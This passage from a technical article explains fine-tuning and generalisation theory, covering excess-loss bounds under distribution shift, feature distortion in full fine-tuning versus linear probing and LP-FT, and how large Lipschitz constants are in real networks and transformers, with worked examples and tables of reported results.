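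The theorem also assumes quadratic growth, meaning moving a distance *t* away from θ_P raises the source loss by at least μ*t*²/2. The distance *D* between the two optima therefore satisfies μ*D*²/2 ≤ 2TV, which gives *D* ≤ √(4TV/μ).

The point of the ball nearest to θ_Q is *D* − *r* away from it. If *K* is the Lipschitz constant of *R*_Q with respect to the weights, the bias is at most *K*(*D* − *r*), and

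$$\text{excess loss on } Q \;\le\; 2\varepsilon_{\text{gen}} + K\,\max\Big(0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{4\,\mathrm{TV}}{\mu}}-r\Big).$$

ε_gen bounds the gap between expected and training loss for every network in the ball. A larger *r* reduces the bias but adds networks to the ball, which can only increase the largest such gap.

With μ = 1, TV = 0.04 and *r* = 0.1, the optima are at most √0.16 = 0.4 apart, so the bias is at most 0.3*K*. The paper's lemma on this distance matches the derivation above, but its final theorem appears to put TV outside the square root. That would make the distance 0.08 and the bias zero, which is wrong.

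Applying the same inequalities to θ_P shows that the pretrained weights have an excess loss of at most 2TV on *Q*, or 0.08 in the example, before any fine-tuning. The limit of 0.3*K* improves on this only if *K* is below 0.27. So a total variation small enough to guarantee a nearby optimum also guarantees that fine-tuning can reduce the loss only slightly. The loss never exceeds 1, so quadratic growth alone gives *D* ≤ √(2/μ), and the formula gives no tighter limit on *D* once TV reaches 1/2. This is the case for photographs and drawings, whose total variation is close to 1 because a good classifier can tell them apart almost every time.

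Two of the assumptions are also hard to meet. Quadratic growth requires a single best set of weights, but in most networks, doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next gives the same function. Many sets of weights then have the same loss, so no positive μ exists. The paper assumes the Lipschitz condition only inside the ball, but the proof uses it all the way to θ_Q, which is outside the ball whenever the bias is positive.

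Fine-tuning can fail in practice because the weights move too little. If a pretrained network computes 2*x* and the new labels follow 3*x*, a cap of 0.1 on the change in slope stops the network at 2.1*x*. On the earlier inputs 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, the loss falls only from 0.53 to 0.43, and more data cannot reduce it further. Gouk and colleagues' tightest caps on weight movement lowered accuracy for this reason. Conversely, *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily distorted photographs, reports substantial gains when a large version of CLIP is free to learn from training images with the same distortions as the test images.

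The world-model paper uses its theorem to argue that a model should reason in the format closest to its pretraining data. In one test, a model solves puzzles about folded and punched paper by either drawing or describing each stage of the unfolding. The drawing version matched the describing version using less than a quarter as many fine-tuning examples. The paper attributes this to the internet having many images of paper folding but few detailed descriptions. That may be part of the reason, but the drawings also show the sheet's outline more completely than the text does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift.

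### Two networks with zero training loss

The excess-loss bound applies to new examples from the fine-tuning distribution. Kumar and colleagues study test data from a different distribution. They compare full fine-tuning, which adapts every layer, with linear probing, which keeps the pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, or head. A new task usually needs a new head, which developers initialise randomly or to zero.

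The smallest example has two inputs and three weights. The network computes *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b* = (1, 1) comes from pretraining and the new head *v* starts at 0. The correct rule is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, so the pretrained features are perfect and only *v* = 2 is left to learn. The only fine-tuning data point is the input (1, 0) with label 2.

Linear probing fits the example by setting *v* to 2, which is correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

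$$\dot v = 2(2-vb_1)\,b_1,\qquad \dot b_1 = 2(2-vb_1)\,v,\qquad \dot b_2 = 0.$$

The weight *b*₂ never changes, because the second input is 0 in the fine-tuning data. The other two rates imply that *v*² and *b*₁² grow equally fast, so *b*₁² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 2, so *v*²(1 + *v*²) = 4, which gives *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60. The network then predicts 1.25 instead of 2 at the input (0, 1).

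Stopping earlier would not help, because *v* rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the error at (0, 1) is never below 0.75. Continuing past the fit would not help either, because by the time *v* reached 2, *b*₁ would be √5 ≈ 2.24 and the prediction at (1, 0) would be 4.47. Fitting the example changes both the head and the features, but only the change in the head affects the prediction at (0, 1).

| | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only |
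|---|---|---|
| Function learned | 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂ | 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ |
| Fine-tuning loss | 0 | 0 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2.36 | 2.83 |
| Distance the weights moved | 1.39 | 2 |
| Theorem 7.1 bound at (0, 1) | 39.4 | 54 |
| Squared error at (0, 1) | 0.56 | 0 |

The trade-off rule from Tseng and colleagues' Theorem 7.1, which combines training loss with the Lipschitz constant, gives the worse network the lower bound, so choosing by the bound would select the wrong network. Both bounds are true but far too high to be useful. The distance between old and new weights is also misleading, since the network that is wrong at (0, 1) moved less. Penalising that distance would make the result worse, because the perfect fit closest to the starting weights (*v* ≈ 1.14, *b*₁ ≈ 1.75) predicts 1.14 at (0, 1). The harm comes from which weights moved, and the total distance doesn't show that.

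The ranking would be reversed if the correct rule were 2*x*₁ + 1.25*x*₂. Full fine-tuning would then be right, and linear probing would be off by 0.75 at (0, 1). The fine-tuning example and the trained networks are the same in both cases, so no quantity computed from them alone can correctly predict the better method in both. The prediction also requires knowing whether the pretrained features are good for inputs that the fine-tuning data leave out.

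### A lower bound on the error

Kumar and colleagues generalise the example to a linear network with *k* features, trained by gradient flow on squared loss. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the error, so it can prove that a method does harm. If *L*_test is the expected squared error on the shifted data, then at every moment of full fine-tuning

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{test}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

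The vector *w*⋆ is the correct rule, written as weights on the raw inputs. The pretrained features are at most a distance ε from ideal ones. The number φ measures the error of the initial head *v*₀ relative to the correct head *v*⋆, with φ² = |(*v*₀·*v*⋆)² − (*v*⋆·*v*⋆)²|. The matrix Σ holds the average products of the test inputs' coordinates, and its smallest singular value, σ_min(Σ), is positive only if the test inputs vary in every direction. The angle θ is the largest angle between the space of pretrained features and the directions that the fine-tuning inputs don't cover.

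The theorem requires the feature vectors to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. The fine-tuning inputs must leave more than *k* directions uncovered, and cos θ must be positive so that the features matter in those directions. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula describes how the error scales but not its exact size.

As in the example, gradient updates leave the features unchanged in the uncovered directions, so the network can predict correctly there only if its head is close to *v*⋆. But the updates also conserve a quantity like *b*₁² − *v*², so the features change when the head does. Moving the head from a bad initialisation to *v*⋆ therefore distorts the features in the covered directions, and the network makes errors there instead.

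Applying the formula to the example requires rescaling the features to length 1 and adding a third input that never affects the label. Rescaling changes the path of training, so full fine-tuning now ends at 2*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂. If the test inputs have uncorrelated coordinates with mean square 1, the formula gives 0.39 for the square root of the test error, but the true value is 1.06.

The theorem covers a narrow range. With a head that starts at zero, the first term in the brackets is always below 1/√*k*, which is 0.022 for a network with 2,048 features, so the lower bound is positive only if the pretrained features are almost ideal. In that range, under slightly stronger conditions, Kumar and colleagues prove that linear probing's error on shifted data shrinks to zero as the features approach the ideal ones, while full fine-tuning's error does not. On the fine-tuning distribution, full fine-tuning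 has the lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because a new head alone can't correct them.

### Ten distribution shifts

To see whether deep networks behave the same way, Kumar and colleagues tested image classifiers on ten shifts. In DomainNet, the fine-tuning data are sketches and the test data are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In Living-17, a network that has learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears must recognise brown bears and polar bears. Another shift is from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. The networks were ResNet-50s pretrained in several ways and, for ImageNet, a CLIP vision transformer. The two-stage method in the table trains the head first and then the whole network.

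| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning distribution, average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Shifted, average of ten datasets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Compared with linear probing, full fine-tuning gained 2 points on the fine-tuning distribution and lost 7 on the shifted data. The loss ranged from 18 to 24 points on DomainNet and two of the ImageNet variants, and from 2 to 6 points on five other datasets. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were built to resemble the original test sets. That fits the theory, which predicts harm only for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. DomainNet, where the loss was largest, is less clear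 evidence. Full fine-tuning was also 5 points worse there on sketches, the fine-tuning distribution, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 of them, so part of the gap may be ordinary overfitting.

Overfitting doesn't explain the whole pattern. Kumar and colleagues also chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted test data, which a developer could not normally do. Full fine-tuning then averaged 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for linear probing.

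A repeat of the Living-17 experiment with weaker pretraining tested the condition on feature quality. Accuracy on the shifted data fell for both methods, but full fine-tuning was now more accurate, at 71% against 66% for the other method.

The direct evidence for feature distortion is weaker. The theory predicts that features change more for inputs like the fine-tuning data than for shifted ones. On Living-17, the average changes were 0.0188 and 0.0167 respectively, a small difference in the predicted direction. In the linear theory, features don't change at all in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, so the real network doesn't closely match that theory.

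### Training the head first

The two-stage method, LP-FT, follows from the role of φ in the lower bound. If the head already fits the task, it moves little during fine-tuning, so the features also move little. In the example, probing sets *v* to 2, which makes the training loss zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Even a roughly correct head helps. If *v* starts at 1.9 instead of 0, full fine-tuning ends at *v* ≈ 1.92 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.04, and the error at (0, 1) is 0.08 instead of 0.75.

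Kumar and colleagues' proof that linear probing followed by full fine-tuning does not distort features covers only perfect features, for which probing alone would be enough. They give no upper bound on the method's error for imperfect features, so the case for it rests on experiments. On average, it was more accurate than either probing or full fine-tuning alone, on both in-distribution and shifted test data. It beat full fine-tuning by an average of 10 points on the shifted data, and on Living-17 it changed the features less than a tenth as much. They count it as best on all ten shifts, but in their figures linear probing is 0.9 points ahead on Entity-30, which is within the margin of error.

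### When a feature is missing

Keeping the features fixed can't work if the new task needs a feature that pretraining never produced. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a case where the correct output is a sum of *m* + 1 ReLU features. The pretrained network matches *m* of them exactly and has one spare unit with tiny random weights.

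Training the head alone fails here because no combination of the old features can replace the missing one. LP-FT doesn't reach zero test error either, because linear probing gives the old features the wrong output weights to make up for the missing feature, and fine-tuning starts from those weights.

The proposed remedy is to let the output layer learn much faster than the hidden layer throughout training, so that the output weights always fit the current features while the hidden weights change slowly. The spare unit turns towards the missing feature long before the others move, because a unit's turning speed is inversely proportional to the square of its length. A unit of length 0.01 turns about 10,000 times as fast as one of length 1 under the same pull.

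Boursier and Flammarion prove that this recovers the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension *d*, however many features the network already had. That many examples are not enough from a random start. The result assumes normally distributed inputs, orthogonal features, a spare unit of vanishing size and, at least in the version for unlimited data, a *d* that exceeds a multiple of *m*². The accompanying experiment is a toy one, but the result shows that one feature can move a long way while the rest stay put, which a single radius *r* cannot express.

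### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with CLIP show the same split between near and far test data. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports accuracy on ImageNet and several shifted versions of it, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

| CLIP network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
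| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| Distance limits (TPGM) | 82.9% | 73.5% | 50.2% | 72.8% | 48.5% |
| Averaged weights (WiSE-FT) | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 points on ImageNetV2, the close replica, and lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The methods in the last two rows, TPGM and WiSE-FT, both reduce how far the weights move. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) explains that TPGM learns a separate distance limit for each layer. WiSE-FT averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, so an equal average halves the distance moved. Both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping the gain on ImageNet. Longer training can also hurt. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt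 Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that as CLIP trains for longer, it fits the fine-tuning distribution better but gradually loses accuracy on shifted data.

Moving back towards the pretrained weights helps only if those weights were good for the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied equal averaging of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights to several fine-tuning methods. The averaging improved all of them on DomainNet, where CLIP already does well without fine-tuning. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures where CLIP does badly, the methods did better without averaging.

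Whether full fine-tuning helps also depends on the pretrained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with a probe on frozen features for models of electrical brain recordings. Full fine-tuning was worse in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points over all 24, while CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. The paper plausibly attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it did not test LP-FT or any other remedy that would help confirm the cause.

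Results for LP-FT are mixed. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied networks that many clients train jointly and then adapt to their own data. LP-FT consistently outperformed the other methods, and on DomainNet, larger feature changes went with larger drops in accuracy across clients. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found that adapting a whole vision transformer to a small dataset often lowers accuracy markedly, even with LP-FT. *FACT* (2026), which studied fine-tuning on a small, deliberately chosen set of examples, recommends training only the head in most cases.

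Freezing the later layers instead can also reduce accuracy. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), fine-tuning only the image-processing part of a model that answers questions about pictures reduced the model's accuracy on two datasets, one of satellite images and one of dog breeds. The language part was left unchanged, so it had not been trained to use the new features it received. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the pretrained information worth keeping depends on the type of shift, so no one choice of layers suits every case.

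These tests used image, image-text and EEG models, so they do not show how often full fine-tuning distorts useful features in text-only language models. Such models often keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, in which case they do not have the badly aligned new head that causes the distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theorem.

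## How large Lipschitz constants are in real networks

Most of the bounds so far multiply a distance by a Lipschitz constant, so they are informative only if the constant is small. The worked examples used constants such as 0.2, 2 and 8, but trained networks usually have much larger ones. Developers can rarely compute these constants exactly, so they rely on estimates that are too high or too low, sometimes by dozens of orders of magnitude.

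### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. For a given combination of active and inactive units, the network is linear, and its steepest slope is the spectral norm of a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these slopes over every combination that some input produces. Each added hidden unit can double the number of combinations, so 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

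Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, credit Virmaux and Scaman (2018) with proving that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. No known algorithm can compute it quickly for every large network, so researchers estimate it with upper or lower bounds.

### Three estimates for one small network

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

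$$h(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+2x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1-2x_2).$$

If both units are active, the gradient is (2, 0), which has length 2. If only one is active, the gradient is (1, 2) or (1, −2), with length √5. The true constant is therefore √5 ≈ 2.24.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The hidden layer stretches the first coordinate by √2 and the second by √8, so its norm is √8. The output layer adds the two units' outputs and has norm √2, so the product is 4. This bound is too high because a change in *x*₂ moves the units' inputs in opposite directions, but the output layer responds most when both units move together.

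Semidefinite programming, which Fazlyab and colleagues applied to this problem in 2019, gives a tighter upper bound by using a property of the ReLU that the product ignores. If a unit's input changes by *z*, its output changes by some amount *a* between 0 and *z*, so *a*(*z* − *a*) is never negative. Adding a positive multiple of this expression for each unit can only increase the squared change in the output:

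$$(a_1+a_2)^2 \;\le\; (a_1+a_2)^2+2t\big[a_1(z_1-a_1)+a_2(z_2-a_2)\big].$$

Suppose the network's inputs change by *u*₁ and *u*₂, so that *z*₁ = *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ and *z*₂ = *u*₁ − 2*u*₂. For any *t* above 1, the largest value of the right-hand side over all *a*₁ and *a*₂ is

$$\frac{t^2}{t-1}\,u_1^2+4t\,u_2^2.$$

Setting *t* = 4/3 makes both coefficients 16/3, and any other *t* makes one of them larger. The squared change in output is therefore at most 16/3 times the squared change in input, so the Lipschitz constant is at most √(16/3) ≈ 2.31. In a larger network, each unit has its own multiplier, and a computer searches for the best set. The name comes from the requirement that the multipliers make a certain matrix positive semidefinite.

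The largest gradient on a dataset gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Both units are active at the inputs (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (3, −1), so the estimate is 2. This is too low because none of these inputs lies where the network is steepest.

| Method | Estimate | Relation to the true constant, 2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient on the data | 2 | Never above it |
| Semidefinite programming | 2.31 | Never below it |
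| Product of spectral norms | 4 | Never below it |

Only the two upper estimates can safely replace the constant in a generalisation bound, because a lower estimate might make the bound smaller than the true error.

### Gaps of forty orders of magnitude

Khromov and Singh avoided the tighter upper estimates because those estimates take too much computation to use on large datasets. Instead, they measured both the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and the largest gradient on the data. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned to separate 45 points in a plane into three classes. The product was 389.1. The largest gradient was 135.8 on the training points and 144.2, only 6% higher, at a million points across the plane. The network is steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to them.

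The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants becomes a much looser bound with depth. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the product was about 10²⁷ before training. After training on ImageNet, it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gradient on a sample of 200,000 images.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower estimate is much closer to the constant that matters for realistic inputs. To test this, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images where a smaller network, ResNet-18, was steepest, and averaged them in pairs. The gradients at the averaged images were higher than at ordinary ones, but by less than a factor of 2. This is good evidence about typical images and mixtures of them, but it can't rule out a thin, steep region that contains none of the sampled images.

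Even the lower estimate is too large for a useful bound on raw images. Their sampling results imply that the largest gradient of ResNet-18's class scores over the ImageNet training images is about 279. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. If 279 were the true constant of the scores, the constant of the probabilities would be at most about 140. With a loss constant of 1, the covariate term in Chen and Xia's bound would then be below 1 only if the distance between the input distributions were under 0.007. Two unrelated images are typically about 550 apart, because each normalised image has 150,528 colour values with a standard deviation of roughly 1.

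### Training time, width and depth

Lipschitz constants grow during training. Khromov and Singh trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units on a small set of one-dimensional signals. Their lower estimate of its Lipschitz constant rose 63-fold, and their upper estimate rose 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower estimate rose 40-fold and the upper estimate 10-fold. The cross-entropy loss may be part of the reason, because it can keep falling as a network makes its scores larger, but the estimates also grew with squared error.

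In the last third of ResNet-50's training, the lower estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of passes through the data, and the upper estimate as the seventh power. At these rates, the lower estimate increases by about 22% between passes 60 and 90, and the upper estimate about 19-fold. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) also derives unbounded growth near convergence from a mathematical model of training. The experiments started from random weights, but if fine-tuning behaves the same way, stopping early should help limit Lip(*g*).

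As width increases, the largest gradient first rises and then falls. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it was 148 with 5 channels in the first layer, 756 with 10, and 106 with 40. The peak is near the width at which the number of weights matches the number of training examples. Narrower networks can't fit all the examples. Networks near the peak can fit them only with abrupt changes in output, while wider networks can fit them more smoothly. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found the same rise and fall in an upper estimate for convolutional networks and ResNets. In Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks, however, the upper estimate eventually rose again.

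Trained networks with more layers had larger Lipschitz constants. Across networks with two to five hidden layers of 64 units, doubling the depth multiplied the lower estimate of the constant by about 4 and the upper estimate by about 10. Before training, the lower estimate fell with depth, so the increase in trained networks came from learning and not from the architecture alone.

As Khromov and Singh randomised more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the largest gradient rose while the network could still memorise them, then fell once it could not. A small Lipschitz constant can therefore be a sign that the network has failed to learn, so the training loss has to be checked too.

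### Why attention has no finite constant

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors. The weights come from a softmax of dot products, so they depend on the vectors being averaged.

A simple case has three tokens with the values *x*, *s* and −*s*, and no learned weights. The output for the first token is the average of the three values, with weights proportional to the exponentials of *x*², *xs* and −*xs*. At *x* = 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. Raising *x* slightly shifts weight from −*s* to *s*, and the output rises at the rate

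$$\frac{2s^2+1}{3}.$$

This is 1 for *s* = 1, 67 for *s* = 10 and 6,667 for *s* = 100. No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every *s*, because a larger *s* makes the weights shift more and moves the values they average further apart.

Attention's Lipschitz constant is bounded if the tokens stay within fixed limits. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from Large and colleagues (2024) that gives a constant of 1 under two conditions. The vectors that enter attention, which have *d* entries each, must have a root-mean-square size of 1, and the layer must divide its dot products by *d* instead of the usual √*d*. In this result, the size of a change in the input is the size of the change in the token that changed most.

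Most transformers rescale their vectors before attention, a step called layer normalisation. This keeps the vectors bounded, but the Lipschitz constant can still be large because the step divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. When the entries are almost equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, and a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

### Transformers with an enforced limit

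Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and instead reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen maximum after each training step. Standard residual connections add a block's output to its input. If the block has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, so twelve such blocks can reach 2¹² = 4,096. To keep the constant at 1, they added (*N* − 1)/*N* of the input to 1/*N* of the block's output, where *N* is the number of blocks.

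The optimiser affects how well such limits work. Muon, a recent alternative to the common AdamW, changes each matrix by an update with norm at most the learning rate η. If weight decay also multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at every step, a norm of *w* becomes at most *w*(1 − λη) + η. A matrix whose norm starts below 1/λ therefore never exceeds that norm. AdamW's steps have no such limit on their norm.

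In small networks, the limits reduce performance little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, a fully connected network trained with Muon and a cap reached about 45% accuracy with an upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant, while one trained with AdamW and weight decay reached the same accuracy with an upper bound of 7,618.8. The capped network also kept more of its accuracy when Newhouse and colleagues altered the images to cause misclassification. A small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly in Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although that baseline may not have been well tuned.

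Larger transformers lost much more. The table shows how often models with 145 million weights predicted the next token correctly on internet text.

| Limit on each matrix's norm | Upper bound on Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

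The model with a useful bound lost almost half its accuracy. The one that matched the standard transformer needed four times as much training text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful for generalisation. Its true constant may be far smaller, because the calculation assumes the worst case in every layer and these assumptions compound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard one. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure a lower estimate of the constant, so it is unknown how far the bound exceeds the true value.

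A Lipschitz constant of 10 can still be too large for text, because replacing even one token can change the input a lot. The token vectors here have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, so replacing one can move the input by up to 2. The Lipschitz bound then allows the output scores to change by up to 20.

### A bound that uses local constants

The lower estimates suggest that networks are much less steep near most data than the worst case allows. *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport* (Hou, Kassraie and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that can benefit from this. It divides the space of examples into *k* parts and uses a local Lipschitz constant for each part *P*, written Lip(*h*|*P*), which is the steepest slope between any two inputs in *P*.

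Let *n*_P be the number of the *n* training examples that fall in *P*, and diam(*P*) the largest distance between two points in it. Inputs have *d* coordinates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(h)-R_S(h)\;\le\;&\frac{CL}{n}\sum_P n_P^{\,d/(d+1)}\max\{1,\mathrm{Lip}(h|P)\}\,\mathrm{diam}(P)\\
&+L\max\{1,K\}\,\max_P\mathrm{diam}(P)\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}\\
&+B\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right\}.
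\end{aligned}
$$

Here *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, *B* is the largest possible loss, and *C* depends on *d*. *K* is a limit on the network's global Lipschitz constant. The theorem requires bounded inputs and labels, independent examples, and a partition chosen without looking at the training examples.

The proof treats the training sample as a distribution and moves its mass to match the true distribution. The first line bounds the average change in loss from moving mass within the parts, where the local Lipschitz constant limits how fast the loss can change. The second line accounts for the chance that a particular sample is worse than average. The third accounts for parts that received too many or too few examples, and is zero if there is only one part.

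Dividing the input range into parts tightens the bound for the steep function from the first section, which is flat except for a rise of slope 100 between *x* = 1 and *x* = 1.01. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the task is classification, for which Hou and colleagues prove a version of the bound without the minimum of 1 on each constant. With constant factors left out, the first two lines are each 100 × 2/√*n* = 200/√*n* when the whole range is a single part. If the range is divided into 20 equal intervals, only one has a positive slope. The first line then falls to 2.2/√*n* and the second to 10/√*n*, while the third adds 4.5/√*n*. For 10,000 examples, the total falls from 4 to about 0.17. The second line still contains the global constant, but multiplied by the width of one interval instead of the whole range.

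Hou and colleagues go further with a one-ReLU network that is flat except on an interval of width 1/*n*. They make the slope on that interval steeper as *n* grows. With a partition of only one part, the bound then grows without limit, but a suitable partition makes it shrink to zero.

### The experiments behind the local bound

The experiments test the theorem on synthetic tasks with one or two inputs. The table shows bounds on the error rate for a two-class task with two inputs. The last column gives a standard Rademacher bound for the class of all functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

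| Training examples | Local constants | One global constant | Rademacher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 1.447 | 18.407 | 39.545 |
| 10,240 | 0.903 | 7.023 | 25.743 |
| 40,960 | 0.582 | 3.813 | 19.246 |
| 81,920 | 0.478 | 2.856 | 16.738 |

Local constants make the bound 6 to 13 times smaller here. It falls below 1, and so stops being vacuous, at about 10,000 examples. However, only the result for 81,920 examples guarantees an error rate below the 0.5 expected from random guessing between two classes, even though the problem is easy enough for a person to solve by looking at a plot.

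The bound barely changed when the number of weights increased by a factor of 1,000, unlike bounds built from layer norms. It fell with suitable amounts of weight decay, early stopping and training on deliberately altered inputs, all of which are known to improve generalisation. Most parts had small local Lipschitz constants, and those near the boundary between the classes contributed most to the total.

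Hou and colleagues found the local constants by computing gradients on a fine grid. This gives only lower bounds on the constants, though with two inputs the error is probably small. They also report the best result over several partitions, while the theorem covers one partition fixed in advance. A developer who tries 50 partitions can correct for this by replacing δ with δ/50, which increases the second line by less than 40% at δ = 5%.

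High dimension is a more serious obstacle, as it was for estimating *W*₁. The first line shrinks only at the rate *n*^(−1/(*d*+1)), or *n*^(−1/*d*) for classification with more than two inputs, although the rate can again depend instead on the dimension of the surface the data lie on. Functions with enough bounded derivatives have the faster rate 1/√*n*, but this rate doesn't apply to ReLU networks because they have corners.

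The partition also becomes a problem in high dimensions. Cutting each of 20 coordinates in half creates about a million parts, so the third line is below *B* only with more than a million examples. For fine-tuning, a developer may be able to avoid this by finding a few thousand natural clusters in the source data and using those as the parts, provided the source data are independent of the fine-tuning examples. Hou and colleagues did not test this.

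### Replacing input dimension with embedding dimension

A network often compresses its inputs into vectors, called embeddings, that vary in far fewer directions than the inputs do. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, use the dimension *d*_k of the embeddings at layer *k*. Up to sampling terms that shrink like 1/√*n*, their bound is

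$$R(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\bar L_k\,C_k\,n^{-1/(d_k+\epsilon)}+2M\,\mathbb{E}\|y-h_k^*\|_1.$$

The term *h*\*_k is the best possible prediction from the embedding, *M* limits how fast the loss changes with that prediction, and ε can be any small positive number. The factor *L̄*_k combines the Lipschitz constant of the layers after *k* with that of *h*\*_k. A developer may use whichever layer gives the lowest bound. Embeddings from early layers may be high-dimensional, while those from later layers are more compressed and pass through fewer layers that could amplify errors.

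At the output, no layers remain, so the network's own constant is 1 instead of a product of layer norms, and only the constant of *h*\*_k is unknown. The last term of the bound remains, and more data can't reduce it. For two classes with 5% of labels wrong at random, the best prediction gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Its average distance to the label is 0.19, which adds 0.38*M* to the bound.

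The theorem also assumes that the network *h* does not depend on the *n* examples. Training makes the network depend on the training examples, so the theorem does not explain the gap between training and test loss. For a fixed network and a loss between 0 and 1, the ordinary sampling bound is already 0.012 for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, in any dimension.

Across five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classes with lower-dimensional output embeddings tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Large pretrained image and language models with lower-dimensional embeddings tended to have higher test accuracy. These are correlations. When Yu and colleagues intervened by narrowing one layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10, the dimension of its embeddings fell, but the product of layer norms rose and the generalisation gap did not consistently shrink.

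### Global or local constants under distribution shift

Yu and colleagues' bound has no term for distribution shift. Hou and colleagues extend theirs to a shift by adding

$$L\max\{1,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\}\,W_1(\mu,\mu'),$$

where μ and μ′ are the old and new distributions of examples, labels included. Lip(*h*) is the global constant, because they state this result with only one part. They say that the analysis also works with several parts, and the first step of their proof shows what the result would be. Inside each part, the local constant multiplies the distance that mass moves. Mass that moves between parts adds up to *B* times the share that moves, whatever the local constants are.

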